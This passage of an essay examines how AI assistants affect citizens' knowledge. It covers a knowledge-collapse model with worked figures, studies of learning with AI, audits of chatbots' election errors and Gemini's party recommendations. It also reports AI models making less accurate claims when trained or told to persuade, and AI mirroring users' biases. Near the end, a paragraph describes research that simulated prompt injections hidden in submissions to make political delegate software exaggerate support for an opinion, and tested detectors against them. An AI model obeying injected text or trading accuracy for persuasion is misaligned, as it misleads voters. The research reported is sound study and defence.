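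Makers of voting advice applications already face a version of this problem, because they choose the issues in the questionnaire. Atkinson and Saproza see it as an advantage of chatbots that users can say which issues matter to them, but users can only name issues they already know about. Everyone can see the same questionnaire, so a party or journalist can complain if an issue is missing. An assistant might mention fraud scores to one claimant and not to another, and neither would know that they had been told different things.

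Even a bias in what an assistant openly recommends can be hard to explain. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and Atkinson and Saproza say such biases are extremely difficult to trace. To find out what an assistant leaves out, auditors could send it the same request from many invented users who differ in age, politics or city, and publish what it told each of them. Narrow rules would be the easiest to check. For example, a rule could require assistants to tell everyone who asks for help with a benefit claim about any known use of automated scoring and the deadline for an appeal.

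## Does reliance on AI weaken the incentive to learn?

An assistant that tells a claimant how to appeal saves her the work of finding out. But in doing that work, she might have learned how the benefit office operates and told other people. If assistants do this work for everyone, the public could know less even though each person gets better advice.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) sets out a mathematical model of how reliance on AI could weaken the incentive to learn. The working paper attracted a lot of attention, partly because Daron Acemoglu had shared a Nobel prize in 2024, but it is theoretical and contains no new data.

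### How the model works

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease develops or what kinds of investment exist, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as her symptoms or savings. Under the model's assumptions, context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who records every symptom correctly still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

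*X* is the precision of society's general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of a person's knowledge of her own situation. The function *G* converts a precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth, which is 68 per cent at a precision of 1 and 95 per cent at a precision of 4.

A person's effort, *e*, adds to both kinds of knowledge. The precision of what she knows about her own situation is

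*Y* = *s* + λ × *e* + τ

where *s* is what she knows without trying, λ is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. In the basic version of the model, the AI adds to *Y* and contributes nothing to *X*.

Her effort also adds slightly to *X*, but she ignores this when she decides how hard to work, because she is one of so many people that her contribution makes no noticeable difference, and others use it only later. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She benefits from repairing her own system, while a public explanation of the bug would mostly help strangers. Downs's voter relies on others to become informed for much the same reason.

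She keeps learning until a little more effort costs as much as it returns:

Δ × *G*(*X*) × λ × *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α − 1)

Here Δ is the extra value of getting both kinds of knowledge right, *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision improves her chance of being right about her own situation, and α > 1 sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. People put in more effort when general knowledge is good, because it makes what they learn about themselves more useful. They put in less when the AI's advice is good, because *g* falls as *Y* rises.

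General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + μ × *N* × *e*) + *d*

where *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, μ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and *d* is how fast the world changes. New diseases appear and offices retrain their models, so *X* falls unless people keep adding to it.

### One case in numbers

Suppose α is 2, *G*(*X*) is 0.8, and *s*, λ and Δ are all 1. The effort condition becomes *e* = 0.8 × *g*(1 + *e* + τ). AI advice of precision 4 then reduces effort by 93 per cent, from about 0.165 without AI to about 0.012.

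At first this person is better off, and she does less work. Her chance of being right about her own situation rises from 72 to 97 per cent, and her chance of being right about both kinds of knowledge rises from 58 to 78 per cent.

The loss comes later, as general knowledge wears away. Suppose μ and *N* are also 1, and the world changes at a rate (*d* of about 0.056) at which an effort of 0.165 keeps *G*(*X*) at 80 per cent. The table shows the long-run values from the same formulas.

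| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Right about general knowledge | Right about own situation | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 72% | 58% |
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 2 | 61% | 92% | 56% |
| 4 | 44% | 97% | 43% |

Moderately accurate advice leaves people slightly better off than no advice, but very accurate advice leaves them much worse off. The parameters behind this result are illustrative, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds more generally, given a mild condition on how much people know without effort. Once advice is good, further improvements help people less and less, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts them more because less of it is left.

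The model implies that there is a best level of AI accuracy for society, which could be high or low depending on numbers nobody has measured. It doesn't imply that more accurate AI is always worse for society, although popular summaries presented it that way, according to Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*.

### When knowledge collapses completely

General knowledge declines in this example but does not disappear. Whether a society can get stuck with none at all depends mainly on α.

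When *X* is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). Leaving constants aside, maintaining an *X* of 0.01 takes an effort of 0.0001. If α is 2, people choose an effort of 0.1 (the square root of *X*), which is far more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, they choose 0.00001 (*X* to the power 2.5), which is a tenth of what is needed, so knowledge keeps falling.

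The two powers are equal when α is 1.25. When α is below this value, and only then, a society that starts near zero knowledge moves toward zero. A society with α below 1.25 may still keep a high level of knowledge if it starts with enough, but if AI advice is accurate enough, it ends at zero wherever it starts.

An α of 1.25 means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 4 per cent. Collapse therefore requires people to respond very strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly people respond, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap in the argument. They expect the response to vary between fields. A doctor could lose her licence or reputation, or be sued, so she won't stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Someone who fills in a tax return once a year has none of these reasons to keep learning.

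A slower decline requires much weaker assumptions. In the basic model, better AI advice lowers *X* even when α is well above 1.25, as in the table.

### Pooling knowledge

In the model, better sharing of what people learn always makes them better off. In the example, if each person's contribution reached about 14 times as many people, an effort of 0.012 would be enough to keep general knowledge at 80 per cent, even with very accurate AI. People would then permanently be right about both kinds of knowledge 78 per cent of the time. MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to pool knowledge.

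The Australian tribunal's private ruling against Robodebt's income averaging is an example of poor pooling of knowledge, because thousands of other claimants needed to know about it.

An AI system could do some of the pooling, but whether it helps people learn depends on its design. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn, while replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. If this applies to public services, a single assistant answering everyone's questions about benefits, tax and housing could be worse for public knowledge than several specialised ones.

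Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate. In their model, a government facing a possible collapse of general knowledge would suppress the advice until that knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer wants to sell a worse product and that countries would struggle to agree on a cap. The policy would also be hard to defend for benefit claims, because claimants would lose money now to preserve knowledge that might help others later.

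### People who would keep learning anyway

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical, makes decisions for a single period and learns only for private benefit. Real societies have experienced people who teach others, correct mistakes and preserve knowledge. She calls them grandmothers, after an anthropological theory that women live long past childbearing because they help provide for younger relatives. AI advice doesn't replace their reason for doing this work. If they add even a small, steady amount to general knowledge, *X* can't stay at zero.

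Her argument makes a large difference in the example. If such people supply a constant 0.05 units of effort, less than a third of what everyone supplied before AI, then with AI advice of precision 4, general knowledge would settle at about 68 per cent instead of 44. That is still below 80 per cent, so her objection is stronger against total collapse than against a long decline.

In public affairs, auditors, legal-aid lawyers and journalists do some of this work, and they did much of it in the Dutch and Australian scandals. Their effort may be less secure than Robbins assumes. A newspaper that loses readers to AI-written answers has less money for reporters. Experts also have to be replaced when they retire, and automating entry-level tasks can stop novices from learning from experts, according to work by Enrique Ide that Robbins and Acemoglu et al. both cite.

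Robbins notes that Acemoglu and colleagues had already considered something mathematically similar. In one extension, AI produces new general knowledge from synthetic data, which it generates without human effort. Zero knowledge is then no longer a stable end point. But as long as synthetic data can't fully replace what people learn, better AI advice still reduces people's effort and lowers general knowledge.

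AI can produce such knowledge most reliably where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Kallel and El Louadi think the basic model underestimates this contribution. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists, and suggest that assistants could also help people write up what they have learned. AI alone seems less able to find out whether a benefit office's fraud scores are right, because somebody has to investigate the claimants.

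Some economists are more pessimistic. Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets make the problem worse because they reward predictions about individuals more than they reward checking claims and reasoning in public. In Baumann and Akçay's model (*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, 2026), each person can have good reason to use AI, yet everyone ends up worse off because AI systems trained on their own output deteriorate. These arguments are plausible but theoretical.

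### Are people sharing less of what they know?

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report a finding by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and places with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

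This fits the model closely. A programmer who gets her answer from a chatbot has solved her problem, but the next programmer can't read the conversation. However, the number of questions is only a rough measure of how much people know, because society loses little if beginners stop asking questions that others have already answered. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may be discussing the same problems in private chats or company wikis. If AI companies train on some of those conversations, their assistants could return part of the knowledge to the public.

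### Do people study less with AI?

Some of the best evidence on effort comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen.

In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by about 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high-school students, relative to graph problems. It fell by 9 per cent among middle-school students and didn't detectably change in Grade 5, where children are about ten. The researchers found no such fall in supervised tests, so students probably hadn't just become faster at word problems.

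College students also seemed to remember less. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a randomly assigned word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would reduce a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. The plausible range for the fall is wide, from 2 to 44 per cent, and the researchers couldn't see which students had used AI. Still, it is difficult to think of another change that would affect word problems, mainly among older students, and only when they were unsupervised.

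Experiments can show AI's effect on learning more directly, but their results conflict. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let some participants use GPT-5 for a set of problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments with fractions, people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. AI users also gave up more often in the reading test, but the difference in the better controlled fractions experiment could have been due to chance.

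*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a similar result from a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers worked on a learning task. Those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test, and they had not clearly saved time on the task.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign that using AI harmed people's later work without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. However, the follow-up came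 straight after the main task.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned.

### Why the experiments disagree

How people use AI probably explains part of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, 61 per cent of people with access to AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group that had no AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay did not.

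In both studies people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been the keenest learners. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but those who asked may have done so because they found the puzzles harder.

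Fan reviews stronger evidence from a trial in which researchers assigned about 1,000 high-school students to different types of help. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did not do detectably worse than those who had practised without AI.

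Incentives may also matter. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so learning fractions earned them nothing extra. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay and that they would have to show what they had learned.

The experiment also fixed the time available for study, to measure how much students learn from AI in a given time, and both groups spent about the same amount of time learning. The knowledge-collapse model instead concerns how much effort people choose to make in the first place. Both could be right, because AI might help people learn more from each hour of study and also lead them to study for fewer hours.

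Citizens who study public affairs usually have no exam to pass, and BallotBot users lost most or all of their lead over guide readers within a week. But none of these experiments tested the whole mechanism. When a student does less algebra homework, nobody else's knowledge of algebra suffers. Fan also warns that the trials are too small and specific to support claims about the whole population, while the large records of AI assistant use don't show what users can do without the assistants.

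### What citizens might stop learning

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their model with investment, medicine and software, where people benefit personally from learning. The model fits voting poorly, because voters already gain almost nothing personally from studying.

If knowledge is useful to a voter only when her vote decides the election, the left-hand side of the effort condition has to be multiplied by *p*. At 1 in 60 million, and with the same parameters as before, her effort without AI would be about 3 billionths, compared with 0.165 for a private decision, so AI advice can't reduce it by any amount that matters. People who follow politics do so mostly for other reasons, such as enjoyment or duty, and better advice about their own situation doesn't remove those reasons.

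AI could displace much more of the by-product information that people pick up while handling their own taxes, benefit claims and loans. This is an inference from the model that none of the experiments above tested. A woman who fills in her own housing benefit claim finds out which facts the office asks for, how it treats irregular income and how long it takes to reply. She learns this to get her money, but she can also use it when she votes or helps a neighbour. If an assistant completes the form from her bank records, she may learn only how much she will receive.

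The effect on other people could be larger than the effect on her. If assistants had quietly got some people's Robodebt debts cancelled, those people would have been better off, but fewer of them might have noticed that others had the same problem.

The amount of knowledge that could be lost in this way is limited. Many people already leave their taxes to an accountant or give up on a claim because the form is too difficult, and an assistant might bring some of them into closer contact with the institution. People who do the paperwork themselves also learn only what the institution lets them see. Few Rotterdam claimants knew anything about the risk model, for example, so an assistant could have displaced little knowledge of it.

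An assistant's design may matter as much as its accuracy. One that asks a claimant to confirm how the office will count her income leaves her some of the work, much as the hints did for the mathematics students. But it would take her longer than an assistant that did everything, and most claimants would probably choose the quicker one.

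## Can an AI assistant understand institutions on a citizen's behalf?

Delegated comprehension means relying on another person or an AI assistant to understand something, and acting on their conclusions. Patients do this when they take a drug that a doctor recommends without knowing how it works. Similarly, a claimant whose AI assistant fills in every form may learn nothing about the benefit office, but perhaps she doesn't need to if the assistant's advice is good enough to act on. Delegation suits a citizen who would gain almost nothing from studying the institution herself, provided that the advice is right and she has some way of telling whether it is.

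### Conclusions, reasons and new cases

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding doesn't pass from one person to another as easily as belief does. If a reliable friend tells a woman that her city's fraud model is unfair, she can know this by taking the friend's word for it. But Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that if the woman understands why the model is unfair, she can also follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases where the facts differ. Taking her friend's word doesn't give her these abilities.

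Suppose an assistant tells a Rotterdam claimant that the risk model treated people unfairly. If it adds that the model used fluency in Dutch, which counts against people of foreign origin, she has not only a conclusion but a reason she can repeat to others. But the city might then replace language with postcode. She has to realise that a postcode can also indicate origin, if immigrants live mostly in certain districts, to see that the problem could remain. Someone who has only memorised the first reason may think the city has fixed it.

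Some philosophers reply that a good explanation can pass on understanding to a listener who already knows enough to use it. Hills accepts that explanations help, so the two sides disagree partly about how much work the listener still has to do.

How much a citizen needs to understand depends on what she wants to do. A voter can manage with just a conclusion, because a vote cast on good advice counts as much as an expert's. But her choice also involves value judgments, such as how many honest claimants a city may investigate to save a given sum. If she lets an assistant settle that trade-off, she delegates a value judgment as well as the research. Hills is mainly interested in moral questions, which she thinks people have reason to work out for themselves.

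To complain, a claimant usually also needs a reason, because she has to say what went wrong. An ombudsman or auditor can then investigate with powers she lacks.

An appeal can require a citizen to apply her argument to new facts. A student accused under Robodebt could have copied out an assistant's argument that her average income didn't show what she earned in a particular fortnight. If the tribunal then asked about a payslip covering three weeks, she would have had to work out whether the argument still held. An assistant might have done this for her at the hearing, if the tribunal allowed it, but she might have been the only person there who could tell if it had the wrong dates for her job.

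### What makes advice worth following

*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, develops Lupia's model of a speaker advising a voter and distinguishes persuasion from learning. A speaker can persuade a voter who trusts him, but the voter learns something only if the speaker has useful knowledge and a reason to be truthful. If their interests differ, the speaker may still have such a reason because the statement might be checked, because lying is penalized, or because making the statement visibly takes effort or money.

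The last of these hardly applies to AI assistants. An official who spends a week writing a warning probably thinks it matters, but an assistant can produce a polished page in seconds.

The penalty needed to deter a company from lying depends on how likely verification is to expose the lie. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by misleading users about a bill and has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. If the chance of getting caught rose to 50 per cent, it would have to exceed only $20 million. But most wrong answers are probably mistakes, which a penalty for lying wouldn't prevent. A penalty for errors would give companies a reason to improve their assistants, or to make them refuse difficult questions.

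AI companies' interests only partly match their users'. A company has good reason to give accurate advice on tax returns, because bad advice will lose it customers. On AI policy, the company's interests may conflict with its users'. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 midterms, including in the primary that Alex Bores lost. A New York voter who asked ChatGPT or Claude about Bores was using a product made by a company with political interests in the race.

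According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users, and Anthropic promises accurate and balanced answers. These promises may be sincere, but a company that wanted to mislead people would make them too. Auditors in 2026 focused on voting rules, candidates and false claims about elections. They could test whether this conflict of interest affects answers by asking several companies' assistants about the same AI bill and checking what each left out.

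Companies may also profit from assistants that please people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an expert's warning that AI tends to mirror users' biases. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that voters should hide their preferences when they ask about candidates. This advice is sensible for someone who wants facts, but a voter who wants a recommendation based on her views has to state them.

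### How often assistants get elections wrong

The condition that a speaker must have useful knowledge is easier to test. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. They wrote full answers from official sources beforehand, and seven analysts graded the models' answers against these. In English, 71 per cent of the models' answers were accurate and complete, 16 per cent omitted something a voter could need, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent, and twice gave the wrong date for the election.

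In Spanish, only 55 per cent of answers were accurate and complete. An assistant could therefore widen the gap between citizens who speak the official language well and those who don't, even if both find it equally easy to use. But De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those for the whole country.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers twice. It found some factual errors in autumn 2025 and none in early 2026. But in the second round, ChatGPT still left out declared candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 per cent of its answers, so it often didn't give users an easy way to check.

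The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots in October 2026, according to NPR. Across all questions, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could have led someone, for example, to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of these questions, Microsoft's Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth.

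Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported much higher error rates. The Straits Times covered its May 2026 audit in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, and AFP covered a later one in *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed an author of the Brennan Center's audit of answers about election conspiracy theories.

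| Audit | Chatbots and subject | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI on elections | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI on elections | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Four chatbots on elections | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models on voting, in English | 12%, including outdated answers |
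| Brennan Center, August 2026 | Major chatbots on conspiracy theories | 32.5% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Seven chatbots on candidates and voting | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Eight models on elections | Almost 40% |

Differences in questions, models and grading probably explain much of this range. Answer length matters too, because an assistant that makes more claims per answer can seem worse even if each claim is just as reliable. If each factual claim has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims has about a 12 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has about a 34 per cent chance. Forum AI's later result is the hardest to assess because, as Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out, AFP didn't report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Forum AI also has a commercial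 interest in demand for evaluations.

An answer can also contain errors and still be right on the main point. The Brennan Center's researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly challenged the chatbots' replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory, although about a third of the answers contained a factual error. A voter who wanted to know only whether voting machines were rigged would have got the right answer, sometimes for bad reasons. But a small error about a deadline can make the whole answer useless. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

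Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had run part of its study through an API, a connection that lets programs use the model directly. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the website and got similar results. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for five of their six models. They tested the sixth, Muse Spark, in the ordinary chatbot, and it did worst, so testing through an API can't explain all the errors. After the May audit, Anthropic asked to review Forum AI's data, and the other three companies didn't comment.

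All these audits cover subjects with plenty of published information. There is usually much less about a benefit office's fraud model, and what exists may conflict. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how three models handle these problems. They gave each model a passage on a German or Dutch party's position and asked it to explain the position. They then removed the passage, made it vague, or added one that contradicted it. A panel of three other AI models judged whether the answers were faithful to the evidence, impartial and suitably certain.

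In the German test, the models scored an average of 97 per cent when the evidence was clear, 86 per cent when the passage was missing, 85 per cent when it was vague and 80 per cent when the evidence conflicted. An assistant would face conflicting evidence about how accurate Rotterdam's model was, and a good one would have to explain the disagreement without pretending to settle it.

### Persuasive answers can be less accurate

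An AI assistant may become less reliable as it becomes more convincing. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had 19 AI models try to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Models became more persuasive when researchers trained them to persuade or told them to use plenty of facts and evidence, but where these methods worked, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

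The persuasive models put more information into their answers, and the amount of apparent evidence may have convinced people. Few people could check all of it during a conversation. The models' success doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

In related experiments for *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. A voter who judged the advice by how convincing it sounded could miss this difference.

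The researchers in both studies told the models to persuade people. Ordinary assistants don't normally have such instructions, so the results are better evidence of what a company or campaign could do with an assistant than of what assistants do now. But a company that trained its assistant mainly to win users' approval might get a milder version of the same problem.

### How Gemini would have advised German voters

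Advice on how to vote needs more than accurate facts, because the assistant also has to match them with what the voter wants. To judge Gemini's recommendations to about 6,000 German voters, Atkinson and Saproza measured how well each party matched a voter's views by

congruence = −Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|

where *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position according to experts, and *w* is how important the voter considers the issue. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. The sum covers taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate change, and a perfect match scores zero.

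Suppose a voter rates the importance of immigration at 5 and taxes at 2, and agrees with two parties equally on climate. Party A is 1 point from her on immigration and 4 points from her on taxes, so these issues add −(5 × 1 + 2 × 4), or −13, to its score. Party B is 4 points from her on immigration and 1 on taxes, which adds −22. By this measure, she would gain 9 by switching from B to A.

Following Gemini's advice would have given just over half of the voters a better match and about 12 per cent a worse one. For more than a third, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to choosing a party about 1.5 points closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance.

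The predicted gain was 43 per cent larger for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested, and 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. The least interested and least educated voters had more to gain because the parties they had voted for were further from their stated views. Gemini doesn't seem to have given them better advice, since its recommendations fell short of the best available match by about the same amount whatever a voter's interest or education.

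Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, although only 15 per cent reported having voted for it. Always choosing the party with the best congruence score would have put the AfD at 19 or 20 per cent, so roughly a third of the gap between Gemini's recommendations and the reported vote appears even with a simple, open formula. Voters may have had reasons for rejecting the AfD that the three issues don't capture, or may have been reluctant to admit voting for it. The other two-thirds came from Gemini's departures from the formula. The far-left Die Linke got 2 per cent of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5 per cent under the formula.

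Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than smaller parties, or that Gemini may place the centre-right CDU/CSU further from anti-immigration voters than the experts do. They couldn't establish the cause, whereas anyone could check the formula's result by looking up the party positions and redoing the calculation.

The match covers only three issues and doesn't measure whether a party is competent, honest or likely to keep its promises. A voter who agrees with the AfD on immigration but considers it a danger to the constitution has a good reason to ignore Gemini's advice. The measure also relies on voters' existing views, even when those views rest on factual errors. If a voter wants to cut welfare because she greatly overestimates what it costs, a closer match with a party may just make her mistake more likely to influence policy.

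### Software delegates

Some researchers would like software to do more than recommend a party. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) develops an idea César Hidalgo proposed in 2018. In an augmented democracy, each citizen could train a personal software delegate on her political preferences. The delegate would help her take part in many more decisions than she has time for, or take part on her behalf.

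Such a system could separate policies that elections bundle together. A voter who likes a party's housing policy but dislikes its fraud model now has to accept or reject both, but her delegate could express a view on the model alone. Swiss voters know less about each proposition when they face many at once, so a delegate could also spare citizens some of the work of learning about them.

Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models were more accurate than a rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people always prefer Bolsonaro's, so they had evidently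 learned some of the ways people disagree with their own side.

A delegate can predict a citizen's choices well without understanding the policies for her. If she supports a fraud model because she wrongly thinks it rarely flags honest people, an accurate delegate will support it too. In the earlier calculation, *q* was the chance that study corrects a vote, and it is zero for a delegate that only imitates her. To correct her mistakes, the delegate would have to choose differently than she would, and she would then need to know whether it had corrected an error or overridden one of her values.

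Delegates are also open to attack. Someone could hide an instruction in a submission, telling the software that reads it to exaggerate support for one opinion. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks, called prompt injections, with opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK. The attacks' success varied with the balance of opinion and the rhetoric the attacker used. He also tested defences, including software that detects injected instructions. But a citizen who never reads the submissions would have little chance of noticing an attack that got through.

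### Who checks the assistant?

A citizen who could reliably recognise an assistant's wrong answers about a fraud model would hardly need the assistant. The appearance of an answer doesn't help much in judging its accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the kinds of source a model cited and the accuracy of its answers. The Straits Times reported that Forum AI said the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

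A citizen could rely on an auditor to check the assistant, but then she needs a reason to trust the auditor, and audits of assistants' answers about elections differ widely. She can stop looking for further checks only when she reaches someone whose competence and interests she can judge, or a result she can see for herself. She sees a result when she appeals a decision, since a tribunal with no stake in the assistant may reject its argument if it is bad, but after an election nobody tells her whether the recommended candidate was the better choice.

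Rational ignorance also applies to checking an assistant's political advice. Even a minute spent checking is worth far more to the average self-interested voter than the expected gain from a better vote. But she has good reason to check advice about her own benefits, and to change assistants if it proves wrong. Companies are therefore likely to face more commercial pressure to give accurate advice on personal matters than on politics.

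Errors matter more when many people share an assistant. Suppose that in an electorate of a million, 30,000 people ask for advice, and bad advice makes 1,500 of them switch between two candidates. If they asked different friends, whose mistakes were equally likely to favour either candidate, the switches would mostly cancel out and typically change the margin by around 80 votes. If they all used one assistant whose mistakes always favoured the same candidate, the margin would change by 3,000 votes.

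A consistent lean in an assistant's recommendations could decide a close election. In Germany's 2025 election, the new party BSW won 4.98 per cent of the vote and missed the 5 per cent threshold for parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes. Gemini hardly ever recommended BSW to Atkinson and Saproza's sample. If 1 per cent of German voters, who would otherwise have supported BSW at the national rate, had followed an assistant that never recommended it, the party would have lost about 25,000 votes. A party just above the threshold could lose its seats this way without any user noticing.

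Popular assistants are worth manipulating because anyone who can change their answers may have a great deal of influence, while a single voter has almost none. An expert at the Brennan Center told NPR that campaigns now write material specifically so that chatbots will repeat it. Stigler and Olson would have recognised the incentive, since a campaign has the resources to study how an assistant picks its sources and a voter doesn't.

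### Competing assistants, published tests and spot checks

Users can compare one assistant's answers with another's. Suppose two assistants each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, an answer on which they agree has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. But if half of each assistant's errors come from a source they share, such as an outdated web page, that chance is about 6 per cent. Agreement is then still evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

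Different AI tools do sometimes make the same error. Before the midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools about a fabricated accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it, AFP reported. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checks. A voter who compared the three tools when NewsGuard tested them would have found that they agreed on a falsehood. One voter told NPR that he often checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Batista thought this was better than asking the same model twice but hadn't seen evidence that it works.

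Like regulators, users should benefit from competition between AI companies mainly on questions where the companies disagree, because one company's assistant might then mention something that another company's assistant left out.

Published tests let one group check chatbots for everybody, and they can improve the products. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research before German state elections in 2024 led to much better safeguards in Copilot. But limited access to data restricted its tests of other chatbots, and De la Fuente and colleagues had to question Meta's chatbot by hand for a similar reason. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for independent audits of chatbots' voting advice, which a politically independent agency could oversee.

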